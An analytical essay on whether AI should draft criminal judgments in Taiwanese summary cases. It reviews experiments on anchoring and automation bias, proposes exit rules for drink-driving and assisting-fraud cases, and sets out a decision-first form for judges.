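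Agudo and colleagues cite this experiment as support for deciding before seeing the AI's advice. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the improvement was for three designs pooled together, and Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between them. A 30-second wait may work as well as recording an answer first, or the experiment may have been too small to tell. Over all the questions, including those the AI got right, people were no more accurate with the slower designs than with immediate advice.

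People who liked and trusted a system more also did worse when its suggestion was wrong. This is a reason to give little weight to the anonymous report that Taiwanese judges were happy with the program's preliminary results.

One experiment of this kind tested experts. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Some saw the AI's findings together with the image, while the rest made a provisional diagnosis first. Those who diagnosed first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. When its findings differed from theirs, they rarely changed their minds and were less likely to want a colleague's second opinion.

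Answering before seeing the AI's answer made the radiologists more independent but not more accurate. The AI was better than they were at this task, and those who saw its answer immediately did slightly better overall, although they also accepted more of its mistakes. The order made very little difference for findings that threatened the animal's life. Making a provisional diagnosis did not add to the time spent on each case, which is useful for a court worried that recording a decision first would slow judges down. These results are uncertain because the study had only 19 participants, split between two groups.

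By contrast, Fogliato and colleagues report that the experiment closest to criminal justice detected no anchoring. In that 2021 experiment, which *Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes and reuses, 531 lay people predicted whether offenders would be rearrested. Each saw 40 real profiles from Pennsylvania, with a statistical model's prediction shown either at the start or only after they had made their own. The model was right in 67 per cent of the reused cases. Fogliato and colleagues also report that no difference in performance was detected between the two orders, and they mention an earlier experiment by Green and Chen in which predicting first produced a marginal gain.

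It is unclear why the results differ. Rearrest is hard to predict from a profile, so participants may have had no firm view for the model to change, whereas Agudo's witness statements pointed to a clear answer. The strength of a person's first view does seem to matter. In an exploratory analysis of 27 people, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that each extra point of confidence, on a five-point scale, cut the odds of switching to the AI's answer by about 42 per cent. If judges are similar, they would keep their verdict in an admitted drink-driving case but more readily change a sentence they were unsure about.

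The case for deciding before seeing advice is moderately good. Wrong advice can lead people to get a judgment wrong that they would otherwise have got right, and asking them to decide first records their judgment before the advice can affect it. Deciding first doesn't solve the separate problem of how people respond to the advice once they see it.

### Errors and omissions in a finished text

A draft judgment is continuous prose, and someone has to notice its errors. Biro and colleagues (2025) tested a similar task with 20 primary care physicians, who reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. According to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, four of the drafts contained errors, either factual mistakes or omissions that could have harmed the patient.

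epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that 20 doctors sent between 35 and 45 per cent of the faulty AI drafts unchanged. Between 13 and 15 of them failed to deal properly with the errors, yet 75 per cent of the 20 considered the drafts safe.

This experiment is probably the most similar to reviewing a draft judgment, because a professional receives a complete text, checks it against other information and sends it out under their own name. But neither summary describes a group of doctors who wrote their own replies, so it is unclear how many mistakes the doctors would have made without AI.

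*For the record*, a review of AI-written clinical notes, explains that omissions may be harder to catch than wrong statements because the reader has to notice what is missing. The review also reports that human checking reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent.

An audit in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* found six omissions and one invention in 50 drafts. The invention described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors deleted it, and the least experienced left it in. When writing by hand, the doctors had left out the same things as the drafts 21 times out of 36, so many of the omissions were probably unimportant.

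This last comparison is a good reason not to blame software for every gap. But a doctor who has treated the patient knows whether there was a splint, while a judge in a summary case knows only what is in the file. The judge was not at the roadside and usually never meets the driver, so the same kind of invention would be much harder to recognise from memory.

Omissions are also more likely in a draft that starts from the indictment. Suppose a driver writes to the court that he used an alcohol-based mouthwash just before the breath test. The indictment predates the letter, so a draft based on the indictment would leave out the mouthwash and still read as a complete judgment. A judge who had read the letter a week earlier, along with twenty other files, may be less likely to notice the omission than one who had read it that morning.

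The Taiwanese groups that criticised the program in 2023 made a similar argument with much weaker evidence, a Purdue University study in which 40 per cent of people reportedly missed errors in AI content. The Taipei Times didn't name the study, but it was most likely one about ChatGPT's answers to programming questions. If so, it supports only the claim that people with some knowledge of a subject can overlook mistakes in a fluent AI answer.

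The 40 per cent figure comes from programming, so it can't show that 40 per cent of judges would miss an error in a judgment. A programmer can often test an answer by running the code, while a judge has to compare the draft with documents. But a drink-driving draft should be far more reliable than the programming answers, which were wrong more than half the time. The figure is also ambiguous, since it could mean that 40 per cent of people missed errors or that people missed 40 per cent of the errors. The experiment with doctors would have been better evidence for the groups to use, but nobody had published it yet.

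### The pull of a proposed sentence

The evidence that numbers influence decisions is stronger, because judges and other legal professionals have taken part in the experiments. Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006), in *Playing dice with criminal sentences*, exposed experienced legal professionals to a sentencing demand that should have carried no weight. In one study the demand came from an irrelevant source. In another the participants knew it was random, and in a third they produced it themselves by throwing dice. In all three studies, their sentences moved towards the number.

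*Anchoring effect*, by Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, describes a related experiment in which judges considered the same crime after a computer science student playing the prosecutor demanded either 34 or 12 months. Judges who had considered the 34-month demand passed sentences almost eight months longer than those who had considered the 12-month demand. That is a little over a third of the 22-month difference between the demands.

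If that proportion held for short sentences, which is untested, drafts proposing two months and six months for the same driver would lead to sentences about a month and a half apart. That difference would come to roughly NT$45,000 at the NT$1,000 a day that the Changhua court set for the farmer.

*Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?*, by Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie, reports studies of more than 600 trial judges in three countries, in which misleading numbers shifted both damages and criminal sentences. Judges also imposed shorter sentences when they had to express them in months rather than years. The cases were hypothetical. Judges might take more care with a real defendant, although they would also have less time.

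None of those numbers came from an AI. *Stuck on Suggestions* fills part of that gap with experts who estimated a quantity in pathology images. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) uses a measure called the weight of advice, which in its basic form is:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A value of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. The average was 0.51, so the experts moved about halfway to the AI's figure, and they moved further under time pressure. If a judge who behaved the same way was thinking of four months before seeing a draft that proposed two months, the judge would settle on about three.

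Moving halfway toward a program's estimate can help, because averaging two estimates often gives a better answer than either one. A pathologist can check the result by counting cells, but a judge has no correct sentence to check against. Letting a draft influence the judge may still be justified if the program's figure is close to what courts usually impose in such cases, because sentences would then be more consistent and depend less on which judge got the case.

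This argument holds only if the program's figure is right for the particular defendant. If the program misread an old conviction, as it might have done with the Changhua farmer's, the judge would feel the same pull towards the wrong number. The experiments with dice suggest that a figure still influences people who know it is worthless. A judge who only vaguely suspects that a drafted sentence is wrong would probably find it even harder to disregard.

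The pathology experts had also made a first estimate without AI, but the AI's figure still influenced their final estimates. Having the judge record a sentence before seeing the draft therefore does little good if the draft then shows a different one. The draft has to repeat the judge's figure or leave a blank for it.

### Lawyers working with AI

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest trial with legal files, and its results are more favourable to AI. The researchers worked with the Superior Court of Los Angeles County on debt cases in which the defendant had not responded. Before the court gives a default judgment, somebody must check that the creditor's documents meet the legal requirements. For example, they must show that the creditor sued within four years of the last payment.

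The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and gave each 12 real cases, with up to ten minutes per case. Some worked alone, while others saw an AI recommendation on each requirement, with quotations linked to the page of the file they came from. The students with AI were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and about a quarter faster. They accepted some wrong recommendations on points that students working alone got right, but they caught most of the AI's mistakes.

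The Los Angeles result seems to contradict the experiments on judging guilt, because people improved even though the advice came first. The difference probably lies in the kind of advice. Agudo's participants saw a bare rating that they could check only against the testimony. In Los Angeles, each recommendation concerned one narrow question with a right answer, and a quotation showed where to look. Checking it took less effort than searching a file, which averaged 55 pages.

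A draft judgment is less helpful in this respect. It combines many separate claims in fluent paragraphs, and a draft made only from the indictment can't cite a page of the police record. Worledge and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment by Nielsen and colleagues, in which 206 law students worked on legal complaints. AI highlighting in the original text saved 30 per cent of the time without a measured loss of quality, whereas AI summaries on their own improved neither speed nor quality. A draft judgment is more like the summaries, because it rewrites somebody else's document.

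The Los Angeles results on missed defects are mixed. Students with AI found 94 per cent of the cases in which the creditor asked for more than the original complaint allowed, compared with 61 per cent for students working alone. But both groups missed half of the gaps in the debt's chain of ownership, and the group with AI did slightly worse on defective addresses. There were few defects of any kind, and Worledge and colleagues warn that some of these differences reflect only one or two cases.

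Their audit of the court's own work matters just as much for a fair comparison. The court's research attorneys had about four minutes for each case. In a random sample of 92 requests, the court rejected none, although six had defects that should have prevented judgment altogether. In a busy court, the realistic alternative to a judge who skims an AI draft may be a judge who skims the indictment. Critics of AI drafting sometimes use a judge who reads everything as the comparison instead.

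Findings from law students checking a creditor's paperwork may not apply to judges deciding whether someone is guilty. Direct evidence on judges using AI mostly concerns risk scores, which estimate whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, describes one study as the first randomised field trial with such scores. Most other studies it covers are laboratory experiments or comparisons of court records from before and after a tool was introduced. A score gives the judge one more thing to consider, but it doesn't supply the wording of the judgment, as a draft does.

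### When the draft agrees with the judge

Nearly all of these experiments gave people advice that could contradict them. A draft written to match the judge's decision never contradicts the judge on a point the judge has recorded. If the judge enters "guilty", the draft supports a conviction, whether or not the entry was right.

The findings about following a wrong verdict therefore apply to a draft-first tool, and to any part of the outcome that a decision-first form leaves open. They don't transfer directly to the rest of a decision-first design, because the judge has no machine verdict to follow. The drop from 49 correct answers to 32 in Agudo's experiment shouldn't be expected when the draft matches the decision the judge entered.

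But answering first also loses one of its expected benefits here. Buçinca and colleagues expected people to study the AI's explanation more carefully when it disagreed with them, because they would want to know why. A judge whose draft always agrees has no such reason to study it. If the judge ticked "guilty" too quickly, or clicked on the wrong box, the program would produce several fluent paragraphs in support of the mistake. Nobody seems to have tested whether this makes people more confident in a wrong decision. The radiologists rarely revised a diagnosis even when the AI contradicted it, so there is little reason to expect more revision from judges whose drafts confirm what they entered.

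Agudo and colleagues recommend instead that a person decide first, the AI give a second opinion to detect human error, and a third party settle disagreements. A draft written to the judge's instructions can't serve as that second opinion. A court that wanted a second opinion would need a separate checking tool, more like the one in Los Angeles.

Some judges think that writing a judgment helps them test their decision. For *AI-Curiosity on the Bench*, Solovey, Flanagan and Chen held focus groups in 2025 with 12 British judges, five of them from the Supreme Court. One participant described thinking the result through as a critical part of writing a judgment. On this view, a judge explaining a conviction may discover that the explanation doesn't work, and would lose that opportunity if given a ready-made draft. This is opinion, not experimental evidence, and it comes mainly from senior judges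 who write long judgments on difficult law. Solovey, Flanagan and Chen see more room for AI drafting in busy first-instance courts, although judges there wanted to keep fact-finding for themselves. In an admitted drink-driving case, writing the judgment may seldom change the judge's mind about guilt. It seems more likely to affect the sentence, because the judge has to give reasons for a particular penalty.

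The evidence on missed factual errors applies much better to judges. A draft can agree with the judge about guilt and still contain the wrong breath reading, the wrong date or somebody else's previous conviction, or leave out the letter about the mouthwash. The doctors in Biro's experiment faced the same problem, because the faulty replies looked like ordinary ones. Judges may be even less alert than the doctors, since a draft that reaches the expected verdict gives no general sign that something is wrong. This is a guess, but judges could miss such errors even if they were as alert as the doctors.

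A proposed sentence pulls a judge's decision toward it, and this effect carries over to any AI draft that contains a figure the judge hasn't already fixed. The Judicial Yuan's program apparently produced such drafts. This is the best-supported objection to its design, because the experiments used judges and the effect appeared even with numbers that deserved no attention. If judges recorded the sentence before seeing the draft, the program's figure could not influence it. They would still have read any figure the prosecutor requested, which is exactly the kind of number that Mussweiler and colleagues tested.

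The effect of a draft on the judge's reasons is the least certain. If the judge has recorded a verdict but no grounds for it, the drafted grounds are a proposal that the judge may accept, much like a drafted penalty. A judge who signs such a draft adopts reasons that somebody else wrote for the judge's own decision. The experiments measured answers, ratings and numbers, but did not test whether people come to believe reasons supplied in this way.

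Courts should not expect the same percentages, even for the effects that transfer. The AI was wrong in a third of the cases in Agudo's experiments, in a quarter of Buçinca's questions and in four of Biro's 18 drafts. Drafts for admitted drink-driving would presumably contain fewer errors, and people may check less carefully when they seldom find any. The sessions were also short, while a judge would use the software every week for years.

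One comparison suggests that habit could matter a great deal. In Agudo's second experiment, fewer than a quarter of participants accepted even one of the three wrong ratings. But the paper cites a report that officials in Catalonia, who use a system called RisCanvi to assess prisoners' risk of reoffending, disagree with it only 3.2 per cent of the time. Only about two in ten prisoners whom RisCanvi classes as high risk go on to reoffend. The 3.2 per cent does not measure error, because many of the assessments are presumably of low risk and the officials may be right to agree in most cases. It does suggest that a laboratory experiment could badly underestimate how often people accept a system's output at work, so a court would have to measure this with its own judges and drafts.

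## Choosing the cases and the parts of a judgment that may be drafted

A court can reduce these risks by limiting which cases the program handles and which parts of the judgment it may draft. The Judicial Yuan chose drink-driving and assisting fraud as simple, single-charge offences, but three judgments from 2025 show how far real cases can differ from that description.

### What makes an offence look standard

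Four features make a case look suitable for automatic drafting:

- There is one charge, so the court has one outcome to record.
- The offence has few elements, meaning things that the prosecutor must prove, so there is less to explain.
- An instrument has measured one of those elements, so the judge can check it against a printed record.
- The defendant admits the offence, so nobody is arguing about the facts.

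A court can approve an offence for drafting once, because the number of elements and the measurement depend on the statute. Somebody still has to check the number of charges and the admission in every case, and again just before drafting, because both vary from case to case and can change before judgment.

Drink-driving cases have the advantage that a measurement can establish the offence. Under Article 185-3 of the Criminal Code, a driver commits the offence with 0.25 milligrams or more of alcohol per litre of breath, and the prosecutor need not show that the driving was bad. But the same paragraph also covers people shown by other evidence to be unfit to drive, and it has two further categories for drugs. To keep the advantage of the breath reading, a court would have to restrict AI drafting to charges that rely on the alcohol limit.

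Even then, the reading gives the level at the time of the test, while the offence concerns the level at the time of driving. If the driver had absorbed all the alcohol before setting off and drank nothing afterwards, a rough estimate is:

level while driving ≈ reading + (hours between driving and test × hourly fall)

If the alcohol level is assumed to fall by 0.06 milligrams per litre an hour, a reading of 0.27 two hours after driving implies a level of about 0.39 during the drive. But if the driver finished the last drink minutes before setting off, the level may still have been rising, and a driver with a roadside reading of 0.27 could have started the drive below the limit. The reading also does not show whether the device was working properly or whether the defendant was the driver.

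### A drink-driving case with two outcomes

On 11 July 2025 the Taitung District Court (臺灣臺東地方法院) sentenced a driver to nine months in prison in case 114-原交易-3. He had been drinking at a building site from 12:00 to 12:30 and drove off without a licence at about 13:00. He collided with a motorcycle and injured its rider. A breath test at 18:03 gave 0.73, almost three times the limit. He admitted the offence to the police, the prosecutor and the court, and a public defender represented him. The judge used the simplified trial procedure, which includes a hearing, unlike summary procedure.

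The man was tested five hours after driving at one o'clock, which complicates a case that otherwise looks easy to draft, with a high reading and a consistent admission. If he drank nothing in between, the delay worked in his favour, because the formula above gives a higher level of about 1.03 at one o'clock. If he drank after driving, the reading is much weaker evidence of his level when he drove. The court discussed neither possibility and relied on the admission, which it found consistent with the rider's account and the documents. In its sentencing passage, it described him as driving after his breath alcohol had reached 0.73, which treats the evening reading as his level before he set off.

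The time of the collision is also unclear. The court's findings don't give it, and its summary of the injury charge places the collision at "the above time" but describes night-time conditions with no lighting. In Taitung the sun sets shortly before six in mid-September, so that description can't be right for one o'clock and is doubtful even for a collision just before the test. The driver may have been driving again towards evening, which would make the gap before the test short, or somebody may have chosen the wrong entry on an accident form. The court didn't need to settle this, because it dismissed the injury charge and the driver admitted the rest. But a program writing a continuous account from such an indictment would have to choose a time or leave it out, and either way a reader might not notice the conflict.

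The outcome causes a more basic problem for the software. The prosecutor had charged the driver with drink-driving and with negligently injuring the rider while driving without a licence. A court can try that kind of injury offence only if the victim complains. The rider had settled with the driver and withdrawn her complaint before argument closed, so the court convicted him of drink-driving and dismissed the injury charge without deciding whether he was guilty of it.

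The 2023 program can't record this because it offers only a single choice between guilty and not guilty. If the judge had ticked "guilty", the program might have drafted a conviction on both charges, and "not guilty" would have been wrong for both. The program would need to let the judge choose an outcome for each charge, including dismissal.

The indictment was also out of date. The prosecutor had since corrected the charge, and the settlement and withdrawal came later. The court counted the settlement in the driver's favour but still weighed the rider's injuries against him when sentencing him for drink-driving. It also explained in a separate paragraph why the dismissal didn't require a return to ordinary trial. A judge drafting from the indictment alone would have had to add all of this by hand.

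### Two cars and one disputed state of mind

Assisting fraud has no equivalent of the breath reading. The defendant's acts are often easy to prove, and the dispute is about what he foresaw. He can be convicted without having intended the fraud if he foresaw that his act might help one and accepted that possibility.

On 24 February 2025 three judges of the Taichung District Court (臺灣臺中地方法院) acquitted a man of this offence in case 113-易-533. He had handed over his car and its keys to someone he knew only by a nickname. Fraudsters then used the car to collect a parcel from a convenience store. They had tricked a woman into sending the parcel, which contained the bank cards and passbooks for four accounts. The man said he had pledged the car for a loan of NT$20,000 and knew nothing about the fraud. He didn't attend the trial, but Article 306 of the Code of Criminal Procedure allowed the court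 to acquit him in his absence.

The judges found it proved that he had handed over the car and that fraudsters had used it, so everything turned on his state of mind. They reasoned that:

- pledging a car for a loan is not unusual, and his account was not obviously contrary to common experience
- fraud groups travel in many ways, including taxis, hired cars and public transport
- a car has many ordinary uses, whereas people normally guard their bank accounts, and accounts in other people's names are a customary tool of fraud

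No other evidence showed that he knew what the borrower of the car intended, so the court gave him the benefit of the doubt. A program trained on convictions for handing over bank accounts could easily apply their reasoning to a car, which these judges refused to do.

A week earlier, in case 114-簡-219, a single judge of the Taichung District Court had convicted another man of assisting fraud. The man had used a friend's car-hire login to rent a car, which he passed to a member of a fraud group. That member later drove it to pay the person collecting parcels of bank cards. The prosecutor had brought an ordinary indictment, but the man confessed and the court moved the case to summary procedure. The judge sentenced him to two months in prison, convertible into a fine.

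In a very brief explanation of the finding of guilt, the judge said that the defendant had admitted the facts at trial and that the evidence in an attached table showed the admission was true. The judge didn't explain what in that table showed that the defendant foresaw a fraud. The use of somebody else's login might suggest that he wanted to hide who was hiring the car, but the judge didn't mention this.

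The two results are not necessarily inconsistent, because the facts differ and one man confessed. But the state of mind that the prosecutor alleged in the pledged-car case is almost the same as the one that the judge found in the hired-car case, namely that the defendant foresaw that the car might help criminals and avoid detection. A program couldn't tell from such an allegation whether the court would accept it. In the hired-car case, the defendant's admission replaced the page of reasoning that the other court needed, so assisting fraud looks standard only as long as the defendant keeps admitting both the act and the intent.

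### Exit rules

An exit rule removes a case from automatic drafting when a specified feature appears. The three judgments support the following rules, some more strongly than others.

Cases in which the defendant denies intent should always be excluded from AI drafting. The judgment's reasons must then answer the defendant's particular account, such as a loan against a car, and the indictment contains at most the prosecutor's answer. The rule must also cover partial admissions. A defendant who says "I lent him the car, but I didn't know" has admitted the act but denied the offence, and a clerk could easily record that as a confession.

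The main reason for treating drink-driving as standard no longer holds when the test is in doubt. A case should therefore leave the program if the defendant disputes the test, the calibration certificate is missing or out of date, there was a long gap between driving and testing, or the reading is close to the 0.25 limit. The court would have to ask toxicologists how long a gap and how small a margin are acceptable. The Taitung case would probably leave the program under this rule, even though the driver disputed nothing.

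Cases with a doubtful confession should be excluded from AI drafting because a program given the entry "confession" will tend to write the standard statement that the confession matches the evidence, even if nobody has compared them. Warning signs include an account that changed between interviews or an admission that might protect another driver. In the hired-car case, the evidence table lists two interviews of the defendant as a witness and one with the police, but the judge's reasons mention only his admission at trial. The judge would need to have compared that admission with the earlier statements, although their absence from the reasons doesn't make it doubtful.

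The rule for unrepresented or vulnerable defendants is harder to design. Summary cases usually have no hearing, so if a defendant has no lawyer, there may be nobody to read the papers from the defendant's side before judgment. That is a good reason to exclude unrepresented defendants from AI drafting. But neither Taichung judgment lists a defence lawyer, and if that is usual for minor cases, excluding everyone without one would leave very few cases for the program to draft. A court could instead exclude every defendant who may not have understood the proceedings, for example because of language, illness or disability. It could exclude other unrepresented defendants if they face a prison term that they can't convert into a fine.

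Courts should exclude cases with several charges until the software can record an outcome and a sentence for each charge. A better form than the 2023 one could solve part of this problem, but the judge would still have to decide how the charges affect each other, as the Taitung judge did with the rider's injuries.

If the legislature amends an article, the court should stop using the program to draft judgments in all cases under that article until the developer has updated and tested it. The training rulings for Taiwan's program stop in 2021, well before the latest amendment of the Code of Criminal Procedure. The date of the offence also matters because the court may have to choose between an old and a new version of the article.

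Software can find some of these features in the indictment, such as the number of charges. It can't find a denial, an objection to the test or a withdrawn complaint that reached the court after the indictment, so the judge or a clerk has to check the file for those.

These rules would also reduce the program's benefit, because they exclude the cases whose judgments take longest to write. The remaining cases are admitted, with one charge and a prompt, undisputed test, and the judge often has little to write in them. A court should estimate how many hours drafting these judgments with a program would save before it pays for one.

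### The judgment part by part

Even in a suitable case, the software needn't write everything. The parts of a judgment differ in how much of their content already exists in the court's records:

| Part | What software could write | What the judge must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Heading | Court, case number, parties and procedure | Confirmation that the procedure is still correct |
| Operative part | Standard wording for each outcome | The outcome of each charge, and the sentence |
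| Facts | The charged facts, or a reference to them | Which facts the court found, with every change from the indictment |
| Evidence | A list of exhibits with page numbers | Which exhibits prove which element |
| Reasons | The text of the law and the rules on burden of proof | Why the evidence is convincing, and why any defence fails or succeeds |
| Sentence | The legal range, and the judge's own figure | The penalty, the circumstances and their weight |

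Software is probably most useful for the list of evidence. In the hired-car judgment, the table of evidence fills about half of the eight pages. One entry dates some bank transactions to July of year 117 in Taiwan's calendar, or 2028, although the fraud took place in 2023. A simple date check would have found this error. In the pledged-car judgment, the court at one point calls the car a motorcycle. Such mistakes are easy to make when copying long documents, and a program that checked every name, date and amount against the file could save more trouble than one that wrote new paragraphs.

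But a complete list doesn't explain the evidence. The same table includes 143 pages of chat screenshots, submitted by the friend whose login the defendant used, but doesn't indicate what they prove. If the screenshots were the evidence of what the defendant foresaw, the judge would have to point to the relevant messages before a program could write a useful sentence about them.

The reasons should be divided into text that software can draft and text that the judges must write. Much of the pledged-car judgment is a general statement about the presumption of innocence and the prosecutor's burden, with references to Supreme Court rulings, which software could insert in any acquittal. The shorter passage about pledged cars and bank accounts contains the reasoning that decided the case, and only the judges could supply it.

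Sentencing also has a mechanical part and a part that requires judgment. In the hired-car case, the judge increased the penalty because the man had reoffended within five years of completing an earlier sentence, then reduced it because he had only assisted. Software could check the five-year period and the order of the two steps. But the judge also had to consider whether the increase would be disproportionate under the constitutional court's Interpretation No. 775. The indictment contained the prosecutor's arguments for the increase, so a program working from it would have had the prosecution's answer to that question ready to use.

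### Whether to bar AI from facts and law altogether

Liu would set a much stricter limit. Her traffic-light scheme sorts documents by how closely they affect the core of adjudication. The red zone bars AI absolutely from finding facts and applying the law, while the green zone covers routine enforcement documents. The yellow zone between them permits limited use under three controls: compulsory human review, traceable output, and a ban on entering non-public material.

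Liu's argument for the red zone begins with the point that language models generate probable text, while the law requires certainty. The models also sometimes invent things, and nobody can fully explain how they produce a particular output. Liu concludes that these traits conflict with due process and with the court's duty to give reasons.

The Supreme Court of Victoria's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence by Judicial Officers* (2026) prohibits generative AI in judicial decision-making. Judges there may use AI to organise material, prepare summaries and chronologies, research law and proofread, but not as a substitute for reading the evidence or finding facts. Quebec's courts similarly allow AI for some supporting tasks but not for judicial reasoning, assessing evidence or deliberation, according to CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning* (2026).

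It is unclear how these rules apply once the judge has decided the case. The Victorian guidelines do not list drafting reasons as a permitted use, but they do not expressly prohibit it either. Liu's term "fact-finding" could mean only deciding the facts, or it could also include writing the facts section. Under the first reading, software could write up findings the judge has recorded without entering the red zone. Under the second, it could draft little more than the heading and the list of exhibits.

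The wider reading is too strict for simple cases. The judge can check the sentence "the breath test gave 0.49 milligrams per litre" against the test record without knowing how the model produced it. Opacity matters far more when the program writes the reasons for rejecting a defence and the judge gave none. Applying the alcohol limit to an undisputed reading is almost mechanical, even though it is application of law. Copying the wrong person's criminal record into the draft could do more harm than letting the program apply the limit.

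Liu's ban on non-public material in the yellow zone also has a practical drawback, because it would keep out the criminal record and the police interview on which a sentence like the Changhua farmer's depends. The ban makes sense for a public chatbot but is less convincing for software on the court's own computers.

*On the relevance of algorithmic decision predictors for judicial decision making* (2021) takes an intermediate position on AI that predicts outcomes. It concludes that such predictions can help a judge in an individual case only if they come with legal justifications, and that only the justifications should matter to the judge. This position would allow AI to contribute an argument about facts or law, which Liu's red zone forbids. A judge could still adopt a well-written justification too readily.

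A strict rule is easy to follow, because a tired judge doesn't have to decide whether a particular sentence is merely wording or part of the decision. A deeper argument for it comes from *Research agenda for algorithmic fairness studies*, which points out that if a human decision-maker is valuable in itself, some decisions must never be automatic, however transparent the system is. Liu's technical objections support only a ban that courts would reconsider as the technology improves, as the Victorian court intends to do with its guidelines. An absolute ban needs the argument from human value, which applies more clearly to deciding the case than to writing up the decision.

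Some research already proposes using AI for work that belongs to the judge. *Generation and Verification of Legal Documents in Fraud Cases* (Lin, 2025), a computer science dissertation at National Taiwan University, proposes a two-stage framework that analyses the elements of the offence and then adapts the text to the style of a judgment. A court could use the second stage after the judge has decided every element. But analysing the elements is the judge's own task, and the verdict in a disputed case of assisting fraud depends on it.

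### Whether people care which stage is automated

Barysė and Sarel (2023), in *Algorithms in the court*, surveyed 269 people in Lithuania in 2021 about four stages of a judge's work: gathering information, analysing it, choosing a decision and implementing it, which included writing up the verdict. For each stage, participants chose the level of automation, from none to full, that they thought would produce the fairest result.

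About 40 per cent of people chose an intermediate level of automation for gathering information, compared with between 17 and 21 per cent for each of the other stages. On the five-point scale, people wanted about half a point less automation for analysing, deciding and implementing than for gathering information, with no significant difference among those three stages. These results give some support to tools that find and list evidence, but they do not support the idea that people are more comfortable with a machine writing the judgment than with a machine helping to decide the case.

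Lawyers were more sceptical than others about automated implementation, by a further 0.29 points. Only about 53 participants were lawyers, so this estimate is imprecise. Barysė and Sarel suggest that the lawyers may have been speaking from experience or protecting their income. The participants were not a representative sample, the questions were not specifically about criminal cases, and the survey predated ChatGPT. It also measured people's beliefs about fairness, and those beliefs could be mistaken.

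The survey's definitions make the result weaker evidence against drafting software than it first appears. The most common choice for implementation was "low" automation, defined as a computer carrying out the decision after a human approves it. A judge who decides a case and then approves a machine's draft would fit that description fairly well. Far fewer people thought the intermediate level would be fairest, where the computer would go ahead unless a person vetoed it within a limited time.

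## Recording the judge's decision before the draft appears

Once a case has passed the exit rules, the judge has to record a decision in enough detail for the software to write it up. Deciding first is only useful if the judge has decided what the draft will contain. The five entries in Taiwan's 2023 program were too few to record such a decision. A judge could have completed them after a glance at the indictment and still kept the Judicial Yuan's promise that the verdict would come before the draft.

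### What the judge has to settle

Before the software drafts a conviction, the judge should have:

- read the case file, including whatever arrived after the indictment
- made a finding on each element of the offence and identified the evidence for it
- answered each point that the defendant raised
- chosen the article of law that fits those findings
- fixed the sentence and the grounds for it

The judge should record the verdict after the findings and the answers to the defence, because it follows from them. The verdict came first in the published lists of the 2023 program's entries. A judge who starts by ticking "guilty" may then look for findings to match, instead of checking whether the elements support a conviction.

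A drink-driving case from northern Taiwan suggests that a finding on every element is worthwhile even when the driver admits everything. According to Shilin District Court's *刑事簡易判決 113年度審交簡字第440號* (2024), a man began drinking rice wine at 20:00, set off for a building site at 06:30 the next morning and gave a breath-test reading of 0.29 at 06:59. He admitted the offence at a preparatory hearing. The court took the facts, the evidence and the law from the indictment and added three items of evidence, including the calibration certificate for the breath-testing device.

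Drink-driving is an intentional offence, and somebody who has slept for a night may believe that the alcohol has left their body. Neither the indictment nor the court's text says when the man stopped drinking or what he believed in the morning. His admission may well have settled the question of intent. But a judge who had to make a separate finding on intent, rather than just tick "confession", would have had to look for the answer in the man's interview.

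### Building the form

The judge should first enter the figures that establish the offence. In a drink-driving case, these are the alcohol reading, the time of driving and the time of the test, all taken from the police documents. If the program filled them in from the indictment, the judge would be approving the prosecutor's numbers. When the judge enters them, the program can compare them with the indictment and stop if they differ. This partly answers the campaign groups' complaint that a program limited to indictments can't detect a wrong figure.

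The form next lists each element of the offence, with a box for the page of the file that proves it. The judge needs at least three possible answers: proved, not proved, and proved differently from the charge. The third answer is for cases like the one in Taitung where the judge corrected the prosecutor's description of a rider and his number plate. The judge writes down the difference, and the draft uses the court's version of the facts.

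No field should have a default answer. If the software preselects "guilty" or "proved", a judge who leaves the field unchanged convicts the defendant. Preselecting these answers will be very tempting where nearly every case ends in conviction, because the default would usually match the judge's decision. The judge should also enter the sentence in an empty box, because a slider that starts at two months already proposes a sentence.

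An acquittal should take no longer to enter than a conviction. If the form records a finding on each element, the judge can mark one "not proved", give the reason in a sentence and go straight to the outcome. In a summary case, the software should then prepare the order sending the case to ordinary trial, since a summary judgment can't acquit. A judge who doubts the evidence must still hold a trial that a conviction would have avoided, and the form can't remove that larger imbalance.

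The form should also let the judge record a separate outcome for each charge, including dismissal, so that it can be used when a complaint is withdrawn. It needs an "undecided" option, which returns the case to the judge's list without a draft, and an option to question the defendant before judgment, which Article 449 requires where necessary. Without these two options, a judge with a doubt could leave the form only by choosing an outcome or closing the program.

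After making these choices, the judge writes or dictates one or two sentences on the decisive evidence in their own words. This note gives the software a real reason to put in the judgment, and a judge who doesn't know the file would find it much harder to write than a row of boxes to tick. *判決白話文5-4》白話判決制度化卡關 司法院優先推判決書簡化* (楊, 2026) reports that 吳祚丞, head of the Judicial Yuan's judicial administration department, thinks the public has less difficulty with the vocabulary of judgments than with understanding why the judge reached a finding. A plain sentence from the judge would help with that, if the software prints it as written.

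The grounds for the sentence need a little structure too. In the Shilin case, the judge listed the man's schooling, his cleaning job, his income of about NT$28,000 a month and the child he was raising alone, but didn't say whether any of these shortened the sentence. 王 (2022), a presiding judge, complains in an article on sentencing for procurement offences (*政府採購法第87條的量刑因子及操作基準*) that courts investigate very little before they sentence and seldom explain adequately why they chose a particular term. The form could have three boxes, for circumstances that made the sentence heavier, circumstances that made it lighter, and circumstances the judge considered but gave little weight. An unsorted list wouldn't show which way each item counted, so the program could get it wrong in the draft.

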